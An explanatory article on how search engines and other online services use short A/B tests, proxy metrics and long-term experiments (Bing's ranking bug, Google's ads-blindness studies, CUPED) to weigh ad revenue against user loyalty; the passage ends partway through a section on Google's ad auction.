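# Short-term metrics and long-term goals: how optimising ad revenue and engagement can cost a service its users

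## What a search engine measures and what it wants

Companies that run search engines, social media feeds and chat assistants change them constantly, and they judge most changes within days or weeks by measuring ad clicks, the revenue from those clicks and user activity. Their long-term goals are to earn revenue and keep users loyal over years. Changes that improve the short-term measurements usually serve these goals too, but not always. Users who see more ads or worse results may take months to leave or to stop looking at ads, and by then the company has long since judged the change a success. Search engines are a good starting point because a few countable quantities determine their income, and because researchers at Google and Microsoft have published a good deal about how they count them.

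### How searches turn into revenue

Search engines are free to use. For each query, the engine returns organic results, which its ranking algorithm selects for relevance, and sponsored results, which advertisers pay for. Advertisers compete for the sponsored places in an auction and usually pay only if the user clicks. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives US revenue from search ads as $114.2 billion in 2025, more than any other online ad format earned. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the business line that contains search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the company's total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

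One can write a search engine's revenue over a month as a chain of six quantities:

revenue = users × sessions per user × queries per session × ads per query × clicks per ad × price per click

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a conference paper from Microsoft, splits a search engine's monthly queries into the first three links. The remaining three links turn queries into money. The paper defines a session as beginning with a query and ending after 30 minutes of inactivity.

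Alphabet publishes figures for the far end of the chain. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% on the year and the average price per click rose 4%. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.04 gives 1.12, in line with the 12% rise in search revenue. The match is close to automatic, because Alphabet calculates the price per click by dividing click-driven revenue by the number of paid clicks, so an outsider learns little about users from it. Paid clicks are the product of the first five links, so the 8% could come from more people searching, more searches per person or more ads on each page. Xinhua reported that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. This suggests that the early links contributed to the rise, but doesn't show how much the others did.

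Ads per query is the link the company controls most directly. It is one measure of ad load, which is how many ads a user sees or how much of the page they fill. If nothing else changes, 10% more ads per query bring 10% more revenue. But revenue is the product of all the links, so the whole gain disappears if sessions per user, queries per session and clicks per ad each fall by a little over 3%.

### What a two-week test measures well

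Companies run A/B tests to find out what a change does. They assign users at random to two versions of the service, keep each user on the same version from visit to visit, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change, and is called the treatment effect.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later textbook with the same title by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, opens with a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 a developer lengthened the title line of ads by joining it to the first line of text below. A few hours into the test, an automatic alert went off because revenue looked too high, but the figure was correct. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Bing's staff repeated the test several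 times over a long period.

Some links in the chain respond quickly. Ads per query changes as soon as engineers alter the page, and clicks per ad follows within hours. Queries per session also moves quickly but is hard to interpret. A user who searches four times in a row may be absorbed in a topic or may have failed three times, and one who searches once may have found the answer or given up. Price per click appears in the logs immediately, but the same advertisers bid to reach both groups of users in an experiment. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search ads group, point out in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that tests which randomise users are unsuited to measuring how advertisers react.

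The number of users cannot change within a test, because the designers fix it when they split the traffic. Sessions per user can change, and Kohavi and colleagues call it the key metric to increase at Bing, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. But it is hard to measure precisely. A longer test normally gives a more precise answer because new users keep enlarging the sample. The margin of error on a percentage effect is roughly proportional to the ratio of the coefficient of variation (the spread among users divided by their average) to the square root of the sample size. For sessions per user, the spread grows faster than the average as the days pass. In Bing's data this nearly offset the growth of the sample, and the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. Running the test longer therefore added almost no precision, and only more users per day would have helped.

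Habits take time to change as well. Companies track them through engagement (measured activity such as queries, clicks or time spent) and retention (the share of users still using the service after a given time). Many also track daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use the service on a given day. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites evidence from 13 organisations that most A/B tests run for two weeks or less. Participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on DAU takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would capture little more than a quarter of it.

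Even clicks per ad, which can be measured quickly, has a component that changes slowly. People who keep seeing poor ads may gradually stop looking at ads altogether, which is called ads blindness. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that short A/B tests might support the idea that "more ads equals more money", but they call the idea misguided in the long term.

In a recent test, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan worked with an Android app store in Asia that had shown one ad above its search results. For 66 days, the store gave randomly chosen groups of users between one and six ad places, in a test covering more than five million people. Having six places instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%, so revenue per place fell by about three quarters. Users in the groups with more ads made up to 3% more searches but installed up to 5% fewer apps through search, and the researchers suggest that they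 had to search more to find what they wanted. Daily engagement fell by up to 2.2%, and it was trending downward among users with four or more ads per search. A manager who tracked only revenue or only the number of searches would have missed the falls in installs and engagement.

### Choosing the number that decides

A company that wants to decide within weeks has to rely on proxy metrics, which it can measure soon and use in place of a long-term outcome. It also needs a rule for when one metric rises and another falls. Companies usually use an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single measure, often a weighted mix of metrics, that determines whether a test counts as a success or a failure. In their textbook, Kohavi and colleagues say that the company must be able to measure the OEC during the test and must believe that raising it causes long-term success.

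Correlation does not meet that second condition. The textbook's example is Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, whose users are less likely to cancel if they have seen more crashes and error messages. This is because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more likely to stay, not because crashes make people loyal.

Revenue fails as the sole OEC for a different reason. According to the textbook, it "could lead to plastering the web site with ads". Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. Any such weighting sets an exchange rate between the measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company counts a 1% change in sessions per user as worth a 5% change in revenue. An extra ad that raises revenue by 3% and lowers sessions per user by 1% then scores minus 2, and the company drops it. If the company counted the same 1%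 change in sessions as worth only a 2% change in revenue, the ad would score plus 1 and the company would launch it.

The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, also rejects short-term profit, because a firm can increase it by raising prices and suffer for it later. The chapter recommends an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) that takes one to two weeks to measure, along with guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen even if it improves other metrics. Metrics also become less useful over time, as happened with the share of users who click, which proved "too gameable" and had to change.

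This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make the measure their target. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from one of their participants. A company might find in past tests that changes which raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. If a team then sends every user a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement goes up but no longer predicts day-60 engagement, because the past tests never included this way of raising it.

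### What a small loss of users costs

To weigh revenue against loyalty, a company needs to estimate what a user is worth. Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value as the guiding principle for an OEC, and a simple version can be calculated from two numbers. The first, m, is the margin per user per month, which is revenue minus the cost of serving and attracting that user. For Google, these costs include payments to browser makers, mobile carriers and device makers for access to their users, which Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists under traffic acquisition costs. The second, r, is monthly retention, the chance that someone who uses the service this month will use it again next month.

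The user brings in m this month, an expected m × r next month, m × r² the month after, and so on. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that m and r stay constant and that nobody who leaves returns, the series adds up to:

lifetime value = m / (1 − r)

In an invented example, monthly retention r is 0.98, so 2% of users leave each month. A user who brings in a margin of m per month is then worth m / 0.02, or 50m. If a heavier ad load raises the margin by 5%, to 1.05m, but lowers retention to 0.979, a user is worth 1.05m / 0.021, which is again 50m. One extra departure per thousand users per month cancels the entire gain, and any more would produce a loss.

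In general, a percentage rise in the monthly departure rate cancels an equal percentage rise in margin. When few people leave, that increase in departures is a very small number of people. At a monthly retention of 0.90, a fall of half a percentage point cancels a 5% gain; at 0.98, a tenth of a point is enough. The dangerous effect is therefore hardest to spot in popular services with settled users. Discounting softens the result somewhat because it gives early money more weight. At a discount rate of 1% a month, retention could fall from 0.98 to 0.9785 before the gain was gone.

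To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retention from 98% to 97.9%, a company needs about 315,000 users in each group over a full month, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions at the usual 5% significance level. A large search engine has enough users for this, but a smaller service may not. The calculation also assumes that the extra departures begin at once. If people take half a year to give up on a service, a two-week test will miss their departures however many users it includes. Sessions per user is useful here because people may visit less often before they stop altogether.

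### Revenue, profit and the user's benefit

Discussions of these services often conflate three goals: the firm's revenue this quarter, its long-run profit, and the benefit to users. An A/B test on revenue per user gives evidence about this quarter's revenue. Long-run profit also depends on who stays, as the lifetime-value formula shows. The benefit to users is distinct from both. For someone with a question, it means finding a good answer with little effort and few distractions, which none of the six links measures.

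The link between the user's benefit and the firm's profit is an assumption. Kohavi and colleagues openly assume that a better experience will bring more users per month, and they add that a controlled test cannot measure this. The assumption is reasonable where people can easily switch. For example, a shop that raises its prices earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors. But people with no good alternative may keep using a worse service, so that retention and profit hold up even though users are worse off.

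Ads make such a loss easy to overlook. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) treat ad load as a price and argue that users are less sensitive to it than to prices in money. If they are right, a service can show more ads with less protest than a subscription fee would cause, and a mild reaction is weak evidence that users do not mind.

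Sometimes one change serves all three goals. *Introduction and Motivation* describes a test Microsoft ran on 3.8 million users whose computers might have had malware that inserted extra ads into Bing's pages. Blocking the insertions made pages load faster and searches succeed more often. It also increased sessions per user and raised annual revenue by several million dollars. The goals are more likely to conflict over the number of queries. Users are best served by finishing a task in few queries, but Bing's executives had made its share of all queries a top goal, along with revenue per search. A ranking bug that gave users poor results increased both queries and revenue.

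## How worse search results can raise queries and revenue

In the A/B test with the ranking bug, one group of Bing users received very poor organic results. Kohavi and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that distinct queries per user in that group rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. By comparison, Bing's longer ad titles had raised revenue by 12%. The bug looked like a success by the executives' goals, which were query share and revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these metrics were a good guide in experiments, Bing should deliberately make its results worse.

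### Why both numbers rose

Queries rose because people who had not found what they wanted tried again. The research firm comScore, which measured Bing's query share, counted identical queries in a row within half an hour as one, so people added to the total when they reworded a failed query but not when they simply repeated it.

Revenue rose partly because people made more queries and partly because they clicked more on ads, which had become more relevant relative to the organic links around them. If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18). The extra queries alone therefore explain only about a third of the gain, and the rest came from earning more on each query.

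Other Bing experiments make this shift towards ads plausible. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a test on more than 10 million users in which Bing changed the background colour of its ads. Revenue fell by 12%, which would have cost over $150 million a year. Users had moved their clicks from the ads to other parts of the page, and the share who clicked on nothing did not change detectably. In several other tests, too, clicks moved easily from one part of the page to another, but whether users clicked at all hardly changed. If most people who search will click on something, making the organic links less useful sends some of their clicks to the ads.

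### What the query count hides

Kohavi and colleagues split monthly queries into three factors (users, sessions per user and queries per session) and decide whether a good search engine should raise or lower each.

The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, because the designers set it. If the two groups differ in size by more than the design allows, the experiment probably has a bug.

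A search engine should normally aim to reduce queries per session, because users are better off finishing a task in fewer queries. Bing's researchers could not easily identify tasks in its logs, so they used sessions instead, having found that queries per task and queries per session are highly correlated. People who give up also search less, so Kohavi and colleagues want the number to fall only if users complete their tasks.

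Sessions per user should rise. With a good way of identifying tasks, the researchers would have maximised tasks per user instead.

The total can mislead. Suppose a user brings one task to each session, and the company tests two ranking algorithms, one better than the other.

| | Queries per task | Sessions per month | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current results | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Worse results | 3 | 18 | 54 |
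| Better results | 1.5 | 22 | 33 |

The worse results raise queries by 35% but cut visits by 10%. If each task takes three queries, the monthly total stays above the original 40 until visits fall by a third. The better results bring 10% more visits but 17.5% fewer queries, so a team with a query target would reject them.

### Making results worse on purpose

Kohavi and colleagues do not report whether users who met the bug came back less often afterwards. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) studied that question in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. They do not name the search engine, but they did the work at Microsoft and thank Bing's relevance team. They split 2.2 million users in the United States at random into two groups of about equal size and followed them for 47 days in early 2011. One group got the normal results. The other got results from an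 older ranking algorithm, which scored about three points lower on NDCG, a standard measure of how near the top an engine places the most relevant results.

The change was mild for many queries. Almost every query returned at least one different or reordered link in the top ten, but many kept the same top three or five, and people seldom look further. Results for some queries did get much worse. For "yahoo email", the old algorithm put Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

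Users had to work harder from the first day, when queries per session were over 2% higher than in the control group. They stayed about 1% higher for the first two weeks. The share of successful queries, those where the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds, dropped immediately.

Sessions per user took much longer to respond. The cumulative figure for the group with worse results was above the control group's for three days and then gradually fell, and the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. The early rise may have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues warn that cumulative results swing widely at first. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's figure has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end of a three-week test. The rise may also have been real, because a person who fails in the morning and tries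 again in the afternoon adds a session. Either way, a team that stopped the test after three days would have seen no sign of harm in its best measure of loyalty.

Over the whole experiment, people with worse results used the engine on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group. This 0.3% drop is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The time between a user's first and last active day was the same in both groups, about 11 days, so Song and colleagues found no sign that more people had abandoned the engine altogether.

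Averages over all users include many who hardly noticed the change. The researchers therefore picked about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse, according to human assessors. They compared about 5,100 people in the degraded group who first made one of these queries after the third week with about 5,300 in the control group who made the same queries. Before that point, the two sets of users behaved alike. Afterwards, those with bad results made more queries than the control group for about a week, then fewer. Their daily sessions dropped by 5% within a few days and eventually by as much as 20%.

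They also changed what they searched for. Queries for reaching a known site, such as "facebook", rose from around 40% of their searches to as much as 64%. The researchers consider the possibility that people stopped trusting the engine with difficult questions and took those elsewhere. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups, because three weeks of slightly worse results could already have affected who was still making such queries.

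The experiment supports the part of the Bing bug account that says people first search more and later visit less when results get worse. Song and colleagues did not report revenue, so the experiment does not test the claim that poor organic results raise ad revenue.

It also does not settle whether bad results lose money in the end. After a 30% rise in revenue per user, visits would have to fall by 23% to return revenue to its starting level, if each visit kept earning the higher amount. Even the worst-hit users in the 2011 experiment did not cut their visits by that much. The comparison is rough, since the bug may have done far more damage than an old ranking algorithm, and 47 days is too short to see everyone who would eventually leave. The long-run loss depends on how many people switch to another engine, so Google's later dispute over queries as a target and its 2020 study of what lower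 quality would cost it are both relevant.

People do not return to their old habits as soon as good results are restored. In one experiment, which also lasted 47 days and may be the same one, Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking both groups after the change ended. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and more than three months later they had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour. A company that measures only while a change is running will miss this part of the harm.

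### Pop-up ads that won their tests

Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up ads. In *Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing*, a blog post about the Bing paper, Linden (2012), who worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-ups won A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The company couldn't remove them until months later, when staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

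Linden gives no figures and does not explain how Amazon measured the damage, so the story is weak evidence about the size of such losses. It is more useful as an example of how a company decides. Once the pop-ups had won, they stayed by default, and anyone who thought they were harmful had to prove it with slower and noisier data. The cause also differed from that at Bing, where worse results led people to search again or choose an ad over a worse link. At Amazon, the ads earned money straight away, and the annoyance took time to affect where people shopped.

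### Why sessions per user rarely settles a test

*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a tutorial on A/B testing, says a good metric needs both directionality and sensitivity. Directionality means that the metric rises when a change is good for users and falls when it is bad. Sensitivity is the ability to detect a difference when there is one. Queries per user is sensitive, but it rose when Bing's results got worse. Sessions per user generally moves in the right direction, given time, but it is so insensitive that most tests detect no change in it.

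One reason is that longer tests add almost no precision, as Bing's data showed. Another is that the real effects are tiny. Bing ran thousands of experiments a year, and according to Kohavi and colleagues, most failed, while the successful ones typically improved key metrics by 0.1% to 1% across all users. Few changed sessions per user significantly. As an illustration, they assume that effects on sessions per user are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A test that showed a 2% improvement would then be eight standard deviations out, and they would look for a bug.

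Detecting effects of this size takes an enormous number of people. For an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

users per group ≈ (4 × coefficient of variation / effect)²

If the spread among users is as large as the average (a coefficient of variation of 1), detecting a 0.25% change requires about 2.6 million users in each group, and detecting a 0.1% change requires 16 million. The coefficient here is invented, but whatever its value, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users because the formula squares the effect size. Kohavi and colleagues say that even Bing had too little traffic to get very low p-values on this metric, which would have made chance a very unlikely explanation.

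When real improvements are rare, a statistically significant result is also more likely to be a false alarm. Kohavi and colleagues show this using Bayes' rule, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% false-alarm rate. If one idea in three works, a significant result is genuine 89% of the time. If only one in 500 works, which is about how often Bing found a change that took little work and brought a very large benefit, the chance falls to 3%. Real improvements in sessions per user are also uncommon, so a single significant rise is weak evidence until someone has repeated the test.

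These difficulties have affected how Microsoft recommends using sessions per user. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues called it a key component of Bing's OEC. In *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, Microsoft's experimentation team considers it a poor measure of success but a good guardrail, because in a well-optimised product it is very hard to improve in a short time but can easily get worse. Using it as a guardrail is sensible for catching large falls, but the metric is still noisy. If a test can reliably detect only falls of 1% or more, a change that reduces visits by 0.3% will usually pass, and ten such changes would together reduce visits by about 3%.

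### Getting more from the same users

Adding users is the direct remedy, but companies have a limited number and want to run many tests at once. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed a method called CUPED that removes some of the noise instead. Much of the variation in sessions per user comes from differences that existed before the test: some people search every hour and others once a week. If Y is a user's number of sessions during the test and X the number in a period before it, the analyst replaces Y with:

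adjusted Y = Y − θ × (X − average X)

The analyst sets θ to the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. This lowers a heavy user's count and raises a light user's, leaving mainly the part that past habits do not predict. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups' average X differs only by chance, so the adjustment does not bias the estimated treatment effect. The fraction of variance removed equals the square of the correlation between X and Y, so a correlation of 0.7 removes about half.

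Deng and colleagues report cutting variance by about 50% on Bing's system, which is equivalent to doubling the number of users. In the example above, 1.3 million people per group would then be enough to detect a 0.25% change. Keeping the original 2.6 million would lower the smallest detectable change only to about 0.18%, because precision depends on the square root of the variance. The method helps little with new users, who have no history. Deng and colleagues also suggest using the gain to halve the length of a test, but that would be a mistake for sessions per user, because adjusting for past behaviour doesn't make people change their habits sooner. In the 2011 experiment, the fall took almost two weeks to show.

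Analysts can also leave out users the change could not have affected. A 10% improvement for users who account for 1% of the total is only a 0.1% improvement overall, and the other 99% add noise. This is why Song and colleagues found such large falls in visits among people who had met bad results. Even within this group, sessions per user did not differ significantly when they split the users into halves by how many of the worst queries they had made, although clicks and the types of query did.

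A service can also substitute a more sensitive metric. Bing tracked time to success, which is how long a user takes to click a result and not come back for at least 30 seconds. Kohavi and colleagues describe it as very sensitive. Song and colleagues' data also suggest that signs of success help predict later visits. They trained a model on three weeks of behaviour to predict whether each person would make more or fewer visits the following week. Past session counts alone did no better than chance, while a model with all their measures, in which clicks carried the most weight, was right 72% of the time. However, it predicted changes in individual habits, not the effect of a new ranking algorithm.

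With substitute metrics, too, it can be unclear whether a rise or fall is good. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives the example of a change that leads to fewer but longer sessions, with more views and less engagement, which could be good or bad. Even a measure of success can fall when the service improves. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) considers a simple rule that counts a query as successful if the user clicks a result and stays for more than 30 seconds. Someone who asks for the time in Rome and reads it at the top of the page doesn't click anything, so a feature that answers the question immediately lowers the success rate under this rule.

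## How users learn to ignore ads, and how Google measured it

A search engine earns less from people who stop looking at its ads, even if they search as often as before. This loss builds up over months and shows in clicks per ad, not in sessions per user. Hohnhold and colleagues found a way to separate it from everything else that affects clicks on Google's search ads. They described the method in a conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), and summarised it in a blog post.

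The paper defines ads blindness and ads sightedness as changes in users' inherent propensity to click on ads or interact with them. A user who clicks less only because today's ads are poor has not become blind to ads, since a blind user also passes over good ads that they would once have clicked. To detect learning, a researcher must therefore compare users who are looking at the same ads but have seen different ads in the past.

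An ordinary A/B test of ad load combines the effect of users learning to ignore ads with the immediate effect of showing more of them. The search engine has already placed its best ads, so the extra ones are usually weaker, and clicks per ad fall on the first day, before users have had time to learn. Hohnhold and colleagues call this immediate change the primary effect. The learned effect is added to it and is often much smaller.

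### Why a longer test is not enough

Running the test for months may not be enough to measure what users learn, because the primary effect also changes over time. Google usually randomises cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser, and it can keep each cookie in the same group for as long as it likes. If the primary effect stayed constant, any drift in the difference between the groups would be due to learning, but even a small change in the primary effect can hide that learning.

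Random assignment does not solve this problem. It protects a test against seasonal changes that affect both groups equally, but not against those that change the size of the treatment's effect. Suppose that in October a heavier ad load immediately lowers clicks per ad by 5%. In December more shops advertise, the extra ads are better, and the primary effect shrinks to 3%. Meanwhile, users have learned to click 2% less. The total is still a fall of about 5% (0.97 × 0.98 = 0.95), so an analyst sees a flat line and concludes that users have learned nothing. Updating the ad system during the test can also hide learning, or make it appear where there is none.

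Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model. Too many things could alter the primary effect, and although most don't, it is hard to predict which will or by how much. Because the learned effect is small, the estimate would depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so managers would have little reason to base an important decision on it. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, points out that anyone who simply runs a test for longer is assuming that the metrics they observe represent the long-term effect.

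### Giving both groups the same ads afterwards

Hohnhold and colleagues solved the problem with new experiment designs, the first of which adds a period before and after the A/B test. In the pre-period, both groups see the usual ads so the researchers can check that the groups behave alike. Then one group gets the new treatment, such as more ads, for up to several months. In the post-period, both groups see the usual ads again.

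A comparison in which both groups get the same version is called an A/A test. Google normally uses these tests to look for faults, because a difference between identically treated groups suggests an error in assignment or logging. In the post-period, Google uses the difference to measure what users have learned. Both groups now see the same ads, so there is no primary effect, and any remaining difference must come from the preceding months. If the control group clicks 100 times per 1,000 ads and the group that used to see more ads clicks 95 times, those users have learned to click 5% less.

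The researchers learn nothing about users' habits until the treatment has ended, a delay they describe as "a real downer in practice". A longer post-period makes the measurement more precise, but people may start to unlearn those habits as soon as the usual ads return, so the effect may fade while it is being measured.

### Drawing a new group every day

The second design gives results while the treatment is still running. It keeps the fixed group, which sees more ads every day, and adds a group that sees the same extra ads but is made up of different cookies each day. The researchers draw these cookies from a large pool that otherwise gets the usual ads. If they draw 1% of the pool daily, a cookie gets the extra ads about once in a hundred days, so its user's habits come almost entirely from the usual ads.

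On any given day, the fixed group and the new group see the same ad load, and only the fixed group has been living with it for weeks. Google calls this the cookie cookie-day comparison. Here are invented results for day 60:

| Group | Ads today | Ads on earlier days | Clicks per 1,000 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual load | Usual load | 100 |
| Drawn today | Heavier load | Nearly always usual load | 95 |
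| Fixed | Heavier load | Heavier load | 92 |

An ordinary A/B test compares the fixed group's 92 with the control group's 100 and finds a fall of 8%. The group drawn today, at 95, lets the researchers split that fall into the primary effect, a fall of 5% from 100 to 95, and learning, a further fall of 3.2% from 95 to 92. If better ads in December raise the new group's figure to 97, the fixed group's figure should rise to about 94, and the estimate of learning hardly changes.

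This design takes more work to run. It needs a third group, a large pool of users and a system that reassigns cookies every day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, object to the burden and propose a method that needs only the two groups of an ordinary test:

learned effect on day t = (treatment on day t − treatment on day 1) − (control on day t − control on day 1)

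The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone. This leaves the change in the treatment effect since the first day, all of which the method counts as learning.

Sadeghi and colleagues calculate that their two-group method is also more precise, but the design they compare it with differs from Google's. That design splits the n users into k cohorts at the start and moves one cohort after another onto the new version. Each cohort has only n/k users, and the variance of the estimate is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance among users. For the two-group method it is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a user's behaviour in one period and in another. With 14 cohorts and a correlation of 0.5, the cohort design has seven times the variance. In a 14-day simulation with a true learning rate of 0.333 a day, the two-group method gave 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The cohort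 design gave 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be useful. Google's daily draw does not split the fixed group into 14 cohorts, so it avoids much of this extra variance.

The disagreement is about whether the primary effect stays constant. The two-group method works only if it does, an assumption Hohnhold and colleagues dropped. Sadeghi and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish learning from a seasonal change in the treatment effect, but they say seasonal changes large enough to matter are rare.

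Both teams may be right about their own products. In one of Microsoft's examples, a test on the home page of its news site, msn.com, replaced the button for Outlook.com web mail with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, probably because confused users kept trying it, and the increase shrank rapidly from day to day as they found out what had changed. Seasonal noise would be unlikely to hide a change that large and fast, but it could easily hide a fall of a few percent in ad clicks spread over three months.

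### The learning curve

With the cookie-day comparison, Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to Google's ad load and ranking algorithms. Users became more or less willing to click depending on the average quality of the ads they had been seeing. In each case their willingness moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. One can write such a curve as:

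learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the final change in clicks per ad, which differs between treatments and can be positive or negative. The time constant τ sets how fast users learn and is the same for all treatments. Users complete 63% of the learning after τ days and 95% after 3τ days.

Because users learn at a common speed, researchers can estimate the final change before users reach it. If the time constant τ were 60 days, a 90-day study would capture 78% of the learning, and dividing the result by 0.78 would give the total. The estimate is less reliable when the effect is still growing steeply at the end of the study. Sigerson and colleagues quote Google's remark that learned effects in its mobile ad-load experiments "still increased, even after many weeks of treatment".

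The curves describe whole groups of users, so a 6% fall in clicks per ad might mean that everyone clicks slightly less or that a few people have stopped clicking.

An invented example shows how such a curve can mislead a company. Suppose that more ads raise revenue by 4% on day one, while clicks per ad drift towards a 6% fall with a time constant of 60 days. If people search as much as before and prices stay the same, the effect on revenue is:

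effect(t) = 1.04 × (1 − 0.06(1 − e^(−t/60))) − 1

| Day | Effect on daily revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0% |
| 14 | +2.7% |
| 30 | +1.5% |
| 62 | about 0 |
| 90 | −0.8% |
| 180 | −1.9% |
| Eventually | −2.2% |

A two-week test would show an average revenue gain of 3.3%, but by the end of it users have done only a fifth of their learning. The company launches the change, and the decision seems right because revenue over the first 90 days is 1% higher than it would have been. The accumulated gain peaks at roughly one day's revenue around day 62 and is gone by about day 154. From then on, the extra ads cost the company about eight days' revenue every year.

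Reversing the decision also looks bad at first. Suppose the company removes the extra ads on day 180. It loses the 4% gain at once, but its users still click 5.7% less, so revenue drops from 1.9% below its original level to 5.7% below. If people unlearn as fast as they learned, revenue takes about 65 days to return to its level just before the removal. Judging by a two-week test of the lighter load, the company would keep the extra ads. At the same speed of unlearning, the difference between the groups would average about 11% less over a two-week post-period than on its first day.

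Showing more ads can raise long-term revenue even if users learn to click on them less. If the immediate gain is g and the eventual fall in clicks per ad is f, the final effect on revenue is (1 + g)(1 − f) − 1, which is negative only if f is larger than g / (1 + g). For a gain of 4%, the threshold is 3.8%, so a learned fall of 2% would only shrink the gain to 1.9%. The experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected generally thought that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, or the other way round. But a smaller gain may no longer justify the extra ads if they have other drawbacks.

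### Predicting what users will learn

In each study, Google usually treated users for about three months. That is too long to wait before every decision, so the researchers looked for short-term measurements that would predict the learned effect. Hohnhold and O'Brien report that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove blindness and sightedness. The researchers measured that quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of its landing page, the page users reach by clicking the ad. People who click an ad and find what they want become more willing to click later ads.

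Google used this model to build an OEC for its ad experiments. In the example above, a short test would show a 4% rise in revenue and a drop in ad relevance. If the model predicted that the drop in relevance would eventually reduce clicks per ad by 6%, the team could multiply 1.04 by 0.94 to estimate a long-term revenue loss of about 2%, and reject the change without waiting for users to learn. Another change might raise revenue by only 1% but improve the ads enough to raise clicks per ad by 2%. Its estimated long-term gain would be about 3%, so the team would choose it over the first.

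The model rests on few observations, because each long study supplies just one. Hohnhold and colleagues note how odd it is to face "extremely small data at Google". With so few observations and many candidate measures, a formula can easily fit past data by chance. Analysts usually guard against this with cross-validation, fitting the model to some of the studies and testing it on the rest. But several of Google's studies tested similar treatments. If one is used to fit the model and a near copy is used to test it, the model will look more accurate than it is. The researchers therefore took related studies into account when splitting the data, and preferred simple models that people could interpret.

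The model predicted users' reactions to a relatively large class of changes to the ads system, but the researchers left out changes to the user interface, which they found much harder to model. For example, a redesign that makes ads look more like ordinary results might raise clicks without changing the ads' relevance, and the model is little help in predicting what users would learn from it.

Ad quality predicts learning, which is some evidence that the measurements are sound. Colleagues had asked whether the learned effects might be an artefact of long-lived cookies, but Hohnhold et al. reply that there is no obvious reason why ad quality should predict such an artefact. They also ran negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect should appear, and checked that stronger treatments produced larger effects. These checks make a pure artefact unlikely, but they are weaker evidence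 of the effects' exact size, which matters when a company has to weigh a 4% gain against a 6% loss.

### A new auction and fewer mobile ads

In 2011 Google changed the ranking function that chooses and orders the ads in its search ad auction. The new function accounted for the long-term impact of showing each ad and gave more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking. Hohnhold and colleagues say that long-term studies were crucial to both motivating and evaluating the change.

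The auction needed such a correction because a disappointing ad also harms other advertisers. The advertiser pays for the click, but the user may then ignore later ads from unrelated companies. Suppose that one ad earns Google an average of 10 cents each time it appears but costs it 2 cents in lost future clicks, while another earns 9 cents and does no damage. An auction that ranks ads by immediate revenue would put the first ad on top, even though it is worth only 8 cents to Google once the lost clicks are counted.

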